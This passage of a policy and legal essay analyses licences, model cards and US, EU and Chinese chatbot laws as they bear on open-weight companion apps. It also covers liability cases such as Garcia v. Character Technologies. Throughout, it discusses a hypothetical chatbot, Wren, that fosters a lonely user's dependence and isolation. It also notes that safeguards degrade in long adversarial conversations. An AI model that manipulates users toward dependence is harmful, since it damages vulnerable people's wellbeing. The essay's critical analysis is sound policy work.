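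Srikumar and colleagues draw a comparison with encrypted messaging, where studies have found that services can often reduce abuse without reading users' messages. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because it relies partly on recipients being able to report abusive messages. The only other participant in Dan's conversation is Wren, so if Dan doesn't see a problem, nobody will report one. A companion app therefore can't easily avoid some monitoring of content, even though Dan gives up some privacy.

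The last objection is that some people use a model without an application builder. Suppose Dan downloads the role-play model to his own computer and writes Wren's instructions himself. No company stores his history, checks his age or can show him a helpline. Partnership on AI accepts that monitoring may not be feasible when people run models on their own devices. It also notes that nobody is sure how many people prefer running a model this way to using one online.

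Dan's case has no application builder to hold responsible, but that doesn't excuse builders where they exist. His remaining protection has to come from the developer's training of the model, the role-play group's warnings, and the program he uses to run the model, which could suggest breaks by default. The site where he found the model can also make dangerous versions harder to find and act on reports about them. Dan could ignore or remove most of these protections. If he did, the people who know him, such as his sister, would be the most likely to notice that something was wrong.

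## What model licences and usage policies assign

When somebody at the eight-person company downloaded the model behind Wren, the company may have accepted legal terms that nobody there read. Up to three documents come with an open-weight model. The model card describes how the developer trained and tested the model and what it does badly. The acceptable use policy lists uses that the developer forbids or restricts, such as fraud. The licence sets the terms for copying, changing and sharing the model. The company has no other agreement with the developer, and these documents leave nearly all the safety work to the company.

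### What the current documents require

The most widely used licence for open-weight models is Apache 2.0, which was written for ordinary code. It lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including for profit. People who pass on a copy must include the licence, mark the files they changed, and keep the existing notices of authorship. The MIT licence is shorter and requires little more than keeping its notice. Neither requires safeguards, and both disclaim warranties. Under Apache 2.0, users are "solely responsible" for deciding whether the model suits their purpose.

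Some developers write their own licences, with rules on use. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, under which they must "appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their AI system. That rule could help Dan, as long as the company knows about the danger.

A responsible AI licence, or RAIL, also contains rules on use, and people who redistribute the model must pass them on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules for five model families. According to the paper, the RAIL for the image generator Stable Diffusion and a licence that DeepSeek has used both forbid exploitative uses. If "exploitative" means taking advantage of vulnerable people, this is probably the closest of the listed categories to what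 Wren does to Dan.

The newest releases have mostly moved away from such rules. The *Gemma Terms of Use* restricts earlier Gemma models, but Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. *Gemma 4* (2026) praises that licence for its "well-understood terms". In August 2026 Meta also chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and published a separate usage policy.

| Release | Licence | Rules on use | Must redistributors pass the rules on? |
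|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before version 4 | Google's own | Part of the licence | Yes, as an enforceable provision |
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | Part of the licence | They must keep a notice naming the licence |
| Stable Diffusion | RAIL | Part of the licence | Yes |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | No |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Separate policy | Not under the licence |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | Separate policy | Not under the licence |
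| Qwen | Mostly Apache 2.0 | Separate policy | Not under the licence |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Only a duty to display its name, for very large businesses | No |

A custom clause in a model licence may have nothing to do with safety. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the paragraph that the Chinese developer Moonshot added to the MIT licence for Kimi K2. It requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the model's name. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has a new licence that also sets commercial conditions for large businesses. A companion app could meet all of these conditions without a safety filter.

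Advice about safeguards is in the model cards. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* "strongly" recommends extra guardrails and tells developers to do their own safety testing. It also makes deployers responsible for assessing and reducing the risks if people under 18 may use their product. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* only encourages developers to add safeguards that suit their product. Apache 2.0 doesn't make any of this a condition of using the model, so a company that ran either model without a filter would be ignoring the card but not breaching the licence. Meta's card also rules out any use that Apache 2.0 prohibits, but this excludes very little because the licence doesn't restrict what people use a model for.

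Neither card reports how safe the model is in long conversations. Both discuss multi-turn use, but Meta's card covers completing tasks and using tools, and Google DeepMind's covers how to format the chat history. Google DeepMind also advises that more context generally improves a model's output, up to a point. That may hold for summarising a report, but a Gemma 4 model became much less safe in the long adversarial conversations described earlier.

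The tests reported in the cards also differ. Google DeepMind ran its safety tests without filters, so the results describe the model alone. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Muse Glimmer with filters on its input and output.

### The 500 most-downloaded models

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| What came with the model | Models | Share |
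|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The 75.2% figure is probably too high. It seems to rest on a search for safety-related keywords, and the list includes "availability", "security" and any word beginning with "capabilit", "environment" or "interact". A card that described a model's capabilities and how to set up its software environment would match two of these terms without mentioning safety. If the figure comes from that search, about a quarter of the models had either a card with none of the keywords or no card.

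By contrast, the 21.2% may be too low, depending on what counts as having a policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the researchers left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including it would raise the share to about 40%. Leaving it out makes sense if the aim is to measure what a downloader is likely to see.

Permissive licences, which allow nearly any use, covered 61.4% of the models. Apache 2.0 covered 223 of them and MIT another 63. Custom licences with built-in use rules covered 17.8%, and Gemma models, which have a separate Google use policy, made up the remaining 3.4% of those with a policy. Since the survey, Google and Meta have released major models under Apache 2.0, so the share of new models with binding use rules may well have fallen.

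### Does a permissive licence cancel a usage policy?

Chae and colleagues argue that a developer weakens its own usage policy by releasing the model under a permissive licence. Apache 2.0 grants broad, irrevocable rights to use and redistribute the work, and its conditions for redistribution don't include following a usage policy. If a developer objected to a use its policy forbids, the user could reply that the licence had already allowed it.

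The researchers also cite section 9 of Apache 2.0 to show that users don't have to accept the licence. That seems to be a mistake, because section 9 in their own marked-up copy covers warranties that a redistributor may choose to offer. The argument is still persuasive without that citation.

It is strongest against a policy like Qwen's, which a downloader may never see. If Alibaba made people click to accept its policy before downloading, the policy might bind them as a separate contract. But someone who had accepted it could still pass the model on under Apache 2.0 to someone who had not. Apache 2.0 also lets people who modify a work add terms to their own modifications, so the role-play group could write use rules for its version even if the original developer had none.

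A host can apply use rules even when the model's own licence has none. A reply to Dawid_M's *GEMMA API. Important question* on Google's developer forum explains that people who use Gemma 4 through Google's API must follow Google's service terms and Prohibited Use Policy, unlike people who download the weights. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer 30B* offers Meta's model under NVIDIA's own trial terms and model agreement. In both cases, the customer has a contract and an account that the host can close.

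Companies that host models don't necessarily take on the safety work. Databricks lists the licences and policies for the models it offers and makes its customers responsible for complying with them. On its page for Muse Glimmer, NVIDIA calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility" and makes users responsible for the model's inputs and outputs.

### Why developers struggle to enforce their rules

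A copyright licence can bind people who never agreed to it, whereas a contract normally binds only the people who accepted it. Copying a protected work without permission is an infringement, and the licence gives that permission, so somebody who breaks its conditions may lose the right to copy.

It is doubtful that copyright protects model weights, because copyright requires a human author and a training program sets the weights automatically. Chae and colleagues note that no precedent has settled the question, but think protection is less likely for weights than for source code. Without copyright, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract and show that the user had agreed to the terms.

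The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025*, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, states that anyone who accesses or uses Llama 4 agrees to it. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that people could reach only through a link and had no real notice of. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), for example, an appeals court refused to hold a shopper to terms linked from the bookseller's website. A company that accepted the licence on Meta's own page before downloading Llama would find it much harder to argue that it had no notice of the terms than one that found a renamed copy elsewhere.

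Developers struggle to enforce even a valid rule against people they can't see. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Llama even though its licence forbids military use. That case attracted attention, but to discover that the eight-person company had hidden a known danger from Dan, Meta would have to learn what the company's employees knew and compare it with what the app told him.

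The penalties also depend on the user's cooperation. Under Google's terms for older Gemma models, a user whose licence Google terminates must delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", which it can realistically do for a model on its own servers but not for a copy on a machine the chatbot company rents.

People copy, rename and re-upload models, often with incomplete documents. backups2's *Muse-1.7b*, a duplicate of another user's model, has a 31-byte description file that contains only an Apache 2.0 tag. arpecious's *Optime 30B* reproduces Meta's card for Muse Glimmer under a new model name. If a fine-tuned model kept the original's card, readers could mistake the original's test results for those of the new version. Large developers can omit documents too. namton1727's *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File* points out that one of Google's own Gemma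 4 pages has an Apache 2.0 tag but no licence file.

### One clause on its way to Dan

Google's terms for older Gemma models contain one of the stronger clauses for passing on restrictions. Anyone who distributes the model must include Google's use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement that governs its use, and must notify subsequent users of them. If the role-play group built its model on Gemma 3, it would have to do both when distributing that model.

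The group must include the restrictions in its own terms, supply a copy of Google's agreement, mark the files it changed, and add a notice file. If it does, the eight-person company can see the rules before it downloads anything. If the group just tags the upload "Apache 2.0", the company may never find out that Google's terms exist. Those terms are written to cover anyone who uses Gemma, wherever they got it, but the company could argue fairly convincingly that it had no notice of them. Google could instead complain to the group if it could find out who was behind the nickname.

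The company keeps the model on its servers and never gives Dan a copy, but Google counts offering the model's functions over the web as distribution. To comply, the company has to put Google's restrictions in Wren's terms of service and notify Dan of them.

When the clause reaches Dan, it restricts his own use of Wren. He has promised not to use it for anything on Google's list, which includes breaking the law, deceiving people and producing sexually explicit material. That is useful against a con artist who wants a script for scam calls, but it doesn't oblige anyone to notice that Dan has stopped answering his sister's calls.

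Another clause makes the company and its users "solely responsible" for what the model writes. Taken literally, that would make Dan partly responsible for Wren's message "Stay up with me a while?" Google also provides the model "as is" and excludes liability as far as the law allows. Dan never negotiated any of these terms, and courts would have to decide whether they could defeat an injury claim.

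If the group had started from Gemma 4, which is licensed under Apache 2.0, it would have had no use restrictions to pass on. Apache 2.0 sets conditions for distributing copies. A company that only runs the model on its own servers isn't distributing any, so it wouldn't have to show Dan the licence.

### Norms and reputation

Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits will be rare, but they expect usage policies to influence people anyway by setting shared standards. They suggest that sites such as Hugging Face should make users acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, let people report misuse, display well-documented models more prominently, and remove models repeatedly linked to harm.

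This is plausible for a company that wants to behave well. An employee worried about Wren could cite Meta's rule on known dangers, and that might settle the argument without lawyers. A large developer may also enforce its policy against an embarrassing customer to protect its own reputation, whereas an anonymous fine-tuner has much less to lose.

But stricter rules don't always improve a developer's reputation. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed its "clean Apache 2.0 license" as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old". In Saini (2026), *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, the head of the industry group OpenUK praised Meta for using a true open-source licence without commercial restrictions. The standard definition of open source, which Mozilla reproduces, forbids licences from discriminating against fields of endeavour. A developer that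 adds rules on use therefore can't properly call its licence open source, and may lose some goodwill among the programmers it hopes to attract.

Good documentation doesn't seem to make a model more popular either. In the survey, a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords in its documentation. Keyword counts are a crude measure of quality, but if users strongly preferred well-documented models, some relationship would probably have appeared. The counts varied mainly by developer, and Meta's and Google's model cards contained more of these keywords than Qwen's. Norms inside a few large companies may therefore matter more than pressure from the people who download their models.

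### Standard safety cards and a rewritten Apache licence

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card to accompany each model. It would list the other models that influenced this one, including any that wrote its training examples or rated its replies. That would help the eight-person company find out whether the role-play group had trained on conversations written by a clingier model. The card would also record whether anyone repeated the safety tests after each change, and state that the results apply only to the exact version tested.

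The card has a space for how the model behaves when a user gradually escalates harmful requests, and tick-boxes for crisis support, such as whether the model suggests emergency resources. Either would improve on the current cards for Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer. But a single tick can't show whether the model stops suggesting help as the conversation gets longer, and the card has no entry for a model that becomes more agreeable over time or encourages a user to depend on it. The card also prioritises the model's origin and makes numerical test results optional. For a companion app, the results would matter more, because a model with a fully documented history can still tell a user to avoid his sister.

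The form's length is also a problem, since it runs to several pages and somebody has to fill it in honestly. Chae and colleagues argue that long disclosures fail mainly with consumers, and that people who build on models are more sophisticated. That argument is less convincing for a hobbyist who shares a role-play model for free, or for eight people who have never trained a model. A shorter card might get more use if the hosting site automatically filled in the original model's details and asked the fine-tuner only about the changes. The researchers suggest such software as future work.

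Their other proposal rewrites Apache 2.0 for models. The new licence would come with Llama 4's acceptable use policy and let the developer end the licence of anyone who seriously breaks the policy. People who redistribute a changed model would have to pass on the licence and note the change in the model card. This would remove the conflict between licence and policy and make the company much more likely to have seen the rules.

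The new text wouldn't solve the other enforcement problems. It licenses "intellectual property or other rights" instead of copyright alone, but a licence can't create a right that the law doesn't recognise. The developer still couldn't see how people used the model. The draft also requires users to accept more, including that the model may produce objectionable content, but it doesn't require anybody to install a guardrail or test a fifty-message conversation. The use policy also raises a question of legitimacy, because a private company would decide what millions of people may do with a model. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such rules are defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and society broadly agrees that the forbidden conduct is wrong. Few people would defend fraud, but they might disagree about how attached a lonely adult should be allowed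 to become to a chatbot.

The two proposals would help Dan most if combined. Meta's rule covers only known dangers, so on its own it gives the company a reason not to test Wren. If the developer stated on its card that the model encourages isolation after forty messages, and the role-play group passed that card on, the company could hardly claim ignorance. The licence would then require it to warn Dan, though he might read the warning and keep talking to Wren.

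## Which party chatbot and AI laws regulate

Like the licences, the chatbot laws that US states have passed since 2025 leave nearly all the safety work to the company behind Wren, but state attorneys general can enforce the laws. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve such laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii already apply, and the other nine start to apply in 2027.

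All twelve laws regulate whoever makes the chatbot available to users, whatever model it runs on (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). The laws generally call this party the operator, which in Wren's case is the eight-person company.

### Reminders and crisis protocols in New York and California

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking emotional questions unprompted, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Wren probably does all of this. The definition seems to require all three features, so a company might try to avoid the law by stopping its characters from asking unprompted questions.

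The operator must have a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring that user to a crisis service, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. It must also tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. Counsel Stack's *§ 1702* (2026) requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. These rules apply to adults and children. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

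California's first law, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), has applied since January 2026. It bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a crisis referral for users who express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish the details. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The law places no duties on model developers and has no clause protecting them.

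These duties do very little for Dan. He never mentions suicide, so nothing triggers a referral. If he talks to Wren from midnight until four, New York's law requires the company to remind him at three that she isn't human, but he already knows that. Neither law requires the company to compare his conversations in the sixth week with those in the first.

According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to have a way to escalate when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, the operator must have an additional intervention for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. An operator couldn't meet that duty with a filter that reads one message at a time unless it also kept some record of earlier messages.

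### California's new rules for children

California went much further on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI, which supported the bill, will have duties as an operator because it runs ChatGPT as well as training the model.

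Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from 1 July 2027 an operator that allows children must by default turn off the use of past conversations in new ones and limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. For users aged 16 or 17, the operator can store old chats to continue later, as long as it doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. It can't give these users memory by default unless it has controls, such as limits on multi-turn conversations, to stop its safety measures from degrading, a decline that researchers have measured over long chats.

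The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. If Dan were fifteen, several of Wren's messages would probably fall under these rules.

If Dan is an adult, his protection depends on whether the company checks ages. An operator must either determine its users' ages or give everyone most of the protections for children. Without an age check, the company would have to limit Dan to an hour at a time, as it would a child. If it checked ages and kept children out, it would avoid most of the new duties, and Dan could stay up with Wren as before.

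The final law's wording also leaves out some sycophancy. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the June version targeted "excessively sycophantic" replies, defined partly as validating what the user wants in order to increase engagement. The final law instead targets excessive praise and flattery, which may not cover a chatbot agreeing with a fifteen-year-old that his sister treated him badly.

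An operator that allows children to use its chatbots must assess the risks to them before offering a new or substantially modified chatbot. Replacing the role-play model behind Wren would probably count as a substantial modification, so the company would have to assess Wren again even though someone else trained the new model. The company wouldn't yet need an independent audit, because operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

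California may also have no rule requiring a break reminder for children in the first half of 2027. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special rules for minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so it presumably takes effect on 1 January 2027, as most Californian laws signed this year do. The new conversation rules don't start until 1 July.

### What four states wrote about model developers

Nebraska, Idaho, Iowa and Colorado regulate most general chatbots, not just companion chatbots. The Nebraska, Idaho and Iowa laws have very similar wording. They require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, have a suicide protocol, and try to prevent certain things when they know the user is a minor, including statements that simulate emotional dependence. But the states differ in how they define an operator and how they protect the developer of the underlying model.

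| State | Who is the operator | When the law protects a model developer | When operators' duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | Whoever makes the service available to the public | When a third-party operator built the service "for such developer" | 1 July 2027 |
| Idaho | Whoever makes the service available to the public | When a third-party operator makes the chatbot available | 1 July 2027 |
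| Iowa | Whoever develops the service and makes it available to the public | When the only reason for liability is that a third party used its model | 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado | Whoever develops a service and makes it public, or offers one to a consumer | No exemption in the official summary | 1 January 2027 |

Idaho's legislators changed both definitions while considering the bill. As introduced, the Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) defined an operator as somebody who "develops and makes available" a chatbot. If a studio built a companion app and a phone company sold it under its own brand, each could have argued that it wasn't the operator, because the studio didn't offer the app to the public and the phone company didn't develop it. The amended *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) drops "develops and", which makes the phone company the operator.

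The amendment also narrowed the clause that protects developers. The original clause protected a model's developer from liability for violations by a system "developed by a third party". A developer could have hired a contractor to build a chatbot on its model, offered that chatbot to the public itself, and still claimed protection. The amended clause covers only chatbots "made available to the public by a third-party operator", so it doesn't protect a developer that runs its own. Idaho passed the bill in early April, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

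Nebraska fixed only part of this problem. The Nebraska Legislature's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in January as LB 1185, also used "develops and makes available" in its definition of an operator. The chatbot rules became law in April as part of the Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), where they follow ten sections on farm data privacy. The enacted definition no longer requires an operator to have developed the service, but the developer clause still covers only a system built "to provide a conversational artificial intelligence service for such developer".

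Read literally, the clause protects the wrong party. The eight-person company built Wren for itself, so the clause wouldn't cover the developer of Wren's model. It might cover a developer that paid another company to build and run a chatbot on its behalf, even though that developer has far more control over the result. The legislature presumably meant something closer to Idaho's clause. The wording probably won't hurt ordinary developers, because Nebraska's duties apply only to operators.

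The Iowa General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services*, approved on 2 May, keeps the narrower definition of an operator, so the studio and the phone company could each still deny being one. Under its more careful developer clause, a developer isn't liable "solely because" somebody else built or trained a chatbot service with its model. The word "solely" implies that a developer might be liable for another reason.

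At one stage, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) covered any business that made a chatbot public or controlled access to it. "Controls access" might have covered some hosts, and developers that offer their models through an API. The *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* replaced this definition with the two-part one in the table, which matches the official summary of the enacted law, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Under this definition, anyone who offers a chatbot to a consumer is an operator, even if somebody else built all of it.

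The governor signed Colorado's act on 29 May. According to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), the act took effect on 12 August 2026, provided nobody petitioned for a referendum. Operators' duties start on 1 January 2027 and their annual reports on 1 July.

The penalties also differ by state. Nebraska, Idaho and Iowa cap civil penalties at $500,000 per operator, though actual damages can exceed that. Healthier Colorado (2026), a group that supported Colorado's law, says the penalty there is $20,000 per violation, with no cap.

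### When a developer does more than release a model

If the developer of Wren's model launched its own companion app, it would become an operator in all four states. Idaho's exemption wouldn't apply because there would be no third-party operator, and Iowa's wouldn't apply because the developer's liability would arise from its own service. Nebraska's clause might give the developer an argument if another company had built and run the app for it.

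If the developer instead sold the eight-person company a version of the model fine-tuned for companionship, Idaho's exemption would still protect the developer, since the company, not the developer, would be offering Wren to the public. Iowa's exemption might not apply, because the developer would have done more than let a third party use its model. But Iowa's attorney general would still have to identify a duty that the developer had broken, and only operators have duties under the chapter. The word "solely" in Iowa's exemption may therefore make little difference unless the developer also helps to run the service.

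The same is true of a developer that knows about a fault, such as one that withholds test results showing that its model encourages isolation after forty messages. Idaho's clause has no exception for a developer that knew about a fault. Iowa's wording leaves room for one, but again the developer has no duty that it could have broken. These clauses limit liability only under the chatbot laws, so Dan might still have a claim under ordinary injury law.

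Fine-tuners get much the same treatment. Nebraska, Idaho and Iowa don't define "developer". Somebody who trains a role-play version of a model probably is one, but either way has no duties unless they offer a chatbot to the public. The hobbyist behind Wren's model could therefore have duties if they put a working demo on a public web page. All three states exclude services designed and marketed mainly for developers or researchers. That exclusion might cover a plain test page, but it is unlikely to cover a page that invites lonely visitors to meet a character.

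The four laws don't give guardrail vendors any duties. If a filter misses a suicidal message, the attorney general would pursue the operator, which could cite the filter as evidence that it had taken reasonable measures, but buying one may not be enough. In August, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules for judging whether an operator's measures to protect minors are adequate. According to Tobey and colleagues, the factors include how effective the available safeguards are, and whether the operator tested, monitored and corrected its system and kept records. A company that had never checked how much of the chat its filter reads would do poorly on these factors.

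Orrick warns that businesses that license a chatbot may know little about its design, and advises them to review how their vendor agreements divide compliance work and liability. The eight-person company could review such agreements only with its filter vendor and its host.

### The EU's chain of duties

The EU's AI Act regulates more of the chain. It distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model from the provider of an AI system built on it. The eight-person company is a system provider because it offers Wren under its own name. The Act applies the term "deployer" only to someone who uses an AI system in their work.

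Since August 2025, Article 53 has required model providers to give companies that build on their models the documentation they need to understand what the models can do and where they fail. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. US chatbot laws have no such requirement. The documentation would be very useful to the company behind Wren.

But the Act largely removes it for open models. A developer is exempt if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk. Part of the reasoning is that an open release is already transparent. That is true of the architecture, but nobody can learn from the weights alone how the model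 treats a lonely user fifty messages into a conversation.

The move to permissive licences may also reduce the documentation that developers owe builders, because some custom licences contain restrictions that disqualify a model from the exemption and Apache 2.0 does not. The role-play hobbyist owes builders no documentation under this article, since the fine-tune used far too little compute to make the hobbyist a model provider.

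Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires system providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026. The article doesn't require a reminder every three hours or a crisis protocol.

For high-risk systems, Article 25 also requires suppliers of components to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. This would apply to a vendor that sells a filter for such a system. A supplier that publishes a component under a free and open-source licence is exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. In principle, then, an open-weight developer has to cooperate too, though it is hard to see how it would sign an agreement with everybody who downloads its weights.

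The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, The National Law Review reported that month. Wren probably isn't high-risk anyway, because companionship isn't a listed use. If the company marketed her as a treatment for depression, she might count as a medical device, and the supplier duties could then apply.

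### China's rules on human-like chatbots

China has come closest to regulating what happens to Dan. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. A final version appears to have followed in April 2026 and taken effect on 15 July. Its details may differ from the draft's.

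The draft placed most of its duties on the service provider, which would be the eight-person company. The provider had to be able to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if it found extreme emotions or addiction. It had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over the conversation if a user clearly expressed an intention to commit suicide. The draft also barred providers from designing a service to replace a user's social contacts.

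Unlike most of the American rules on dependence, the Chinese draft's rules weren't limited to children. A company following them would have had good reason to notice that Dan had stopped answering his sister's calls, but it would also have had to examine what he wrote at one in the morning. Users in China have more cause than most to worry about who else might see such messages. Like the state laws, the draft didn't cover a foreign developer whose weights a Chinese company downloaded, because that developer wasn't providing the service.

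### Upstream faults under operator-based law

The case for regulating operators is strong. Most of the duties in these laws require a running product, which only the company behind Wren has. A regulator can also find that company easily, but might never discover who trained the role-play version. Regulating operators also lets hobbyists publish models without having to follow the chatbot laws of twelve states.

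Laws that regulate operators could indirectly improve how model developers and filter vendors behave. If the company risks a penalty for what Wren writes, it has a reason to prefer models with published test results and vendors that describe their filters honestly. This works best when the company has some bargaining power and poorly when it pays the developer nothing, although if many such companies chose a better-documented model, that might have some effect.

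Small operators bear much of the burden of compliance. The American Innovators Network, a trade group, argued that the June version of SB 1119 would burden startups disproportionately. The final law's audit exemption partly addresses that complaint, but an operator that allows children still has to assess the risks of a model it didn't train.

A more serious objection is that no one may be legally responsible for a fault in the original weights. Suppose 500 companies build companion chatbots on a model that starts encouraging users to isolate themselves after forty messages. The state laws require each company to deal with the fault in its own product, but the developer, which could test for it once and warn them all, has no duty to do so. In the EU, the open-source exemption removes the documentation duty that might have revealed the fault.

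Legislators can divide responsibility between developers and the companies that use their systems, known as deployers. In the same session as its chatbot law, Colorado passed a law on automated decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*, that law divides liability for discriminatory decisions between developers and deployers based on their relative fault. A developer isn't liable if the deployer uses the system in a way the developer didn't intend, advertise or agree to by contract. This approach would be harder to apply to Wren, because a developer that releases a general-purpose model can say it intended almost any lawful use.

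Connecticut places a far-reaching duty on operators instead. Its law, as Tobey and colleagues describe it, forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. To comply, an operator has to know what its model might do as well as what it has done so far. The model's developer may already have test results that would show this, but the law doesn't require the developer to share them.

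## Who is liable after a chatbot causes harm

State attorneys general enforce most of the duties that chatbot laws place on operators, so someone who wants compensation will often have to rely on ordinary injury law. Suppose Dan is hospitalized for severe depression at the end of his sixth week with Wren, loses three months' wages, and wants compensation.

### Four claims Dan could bring

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care to avoid a foreseeable harm. Dan would have to show that the eight-person company owed him that care, fell short of it, and so caused his illness. If an employee had read his logs and done nothing, that would be strong evidence. Causation would be harder to prove, because he was already sleeping badly when he met Wren.

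A product-defect claim is about the product more than about anyone's conduct. Dan might argue that Wren's design was unreasonably dangerous because the chatbot asked him to stay up and nothing in the app limited late-night use. In many US states he would also have to show that a safer design was practical, and a session limit clearly is.

A failure-to-warn claim requires that the seller knew or should have known of a danger that its customers were unaware of, and failed to warn them about it. It also requires that a warning could have made a difference. If Dan never reads warnings, or would have kept talking to Wren anyway, the claim fails.

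The maker of a component can be liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker can also be liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product, and this made the product defective and caused the harm. Wren's model is arguably a component. If the developer's original weights already encouraged lonely people to isolate themselves, Dan could try to hold the developer liable on the first ground. If only the hobbyist's role-play training caused the fault, the developer should not be liable.

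### Air Canada and its chatbot

A business that talks to the public through a chatbot can't easily blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot's answer was that Moffatt could claim the discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave. A British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument, found the airline negligent, and awarded about C$812, including interest and fees.

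This was a small claim about a refund, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning still applies fairly naturally to the company that offers Wren to the public. But the tribunal didn't need to decide whether the airline could recover the money from whoever built the chatbot.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American injury case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. According to her complaint, he had started using the app about ten months earlier and mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. One of them told him it loved him and asked him to ignore other women's interest. He spent more time alone in his room and left his school basketball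 team. His therapist didn't know about the app and thought social media was the problem. His parents took away his phone, but he found it and exchanged messages with the same character moments before he died.

In May 2025 the judge let all of Garcia's claims go ahead except intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that the app caused Sewell's death.

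Character.AI argued that product liability didn't apply because its app was a service. The court separated the app's design from the ideas and words in its conversations, which courts don't generally treat as products. Garcia had complained about both, and the court let her product claims proceed only as far as they arose from design choices, such as the lack of an age check and the characters' human mannerisms. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, identifies the same approach in recent litigation over social media addiction.

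Dan would therefore do better to challenge the missing limit on late-night sessions than the message "Stay up with me a while?" But the distinction between design and words is hard to maintain for a chatbot, because Wren's system prompt is a design choice that affects Dan only through her words.

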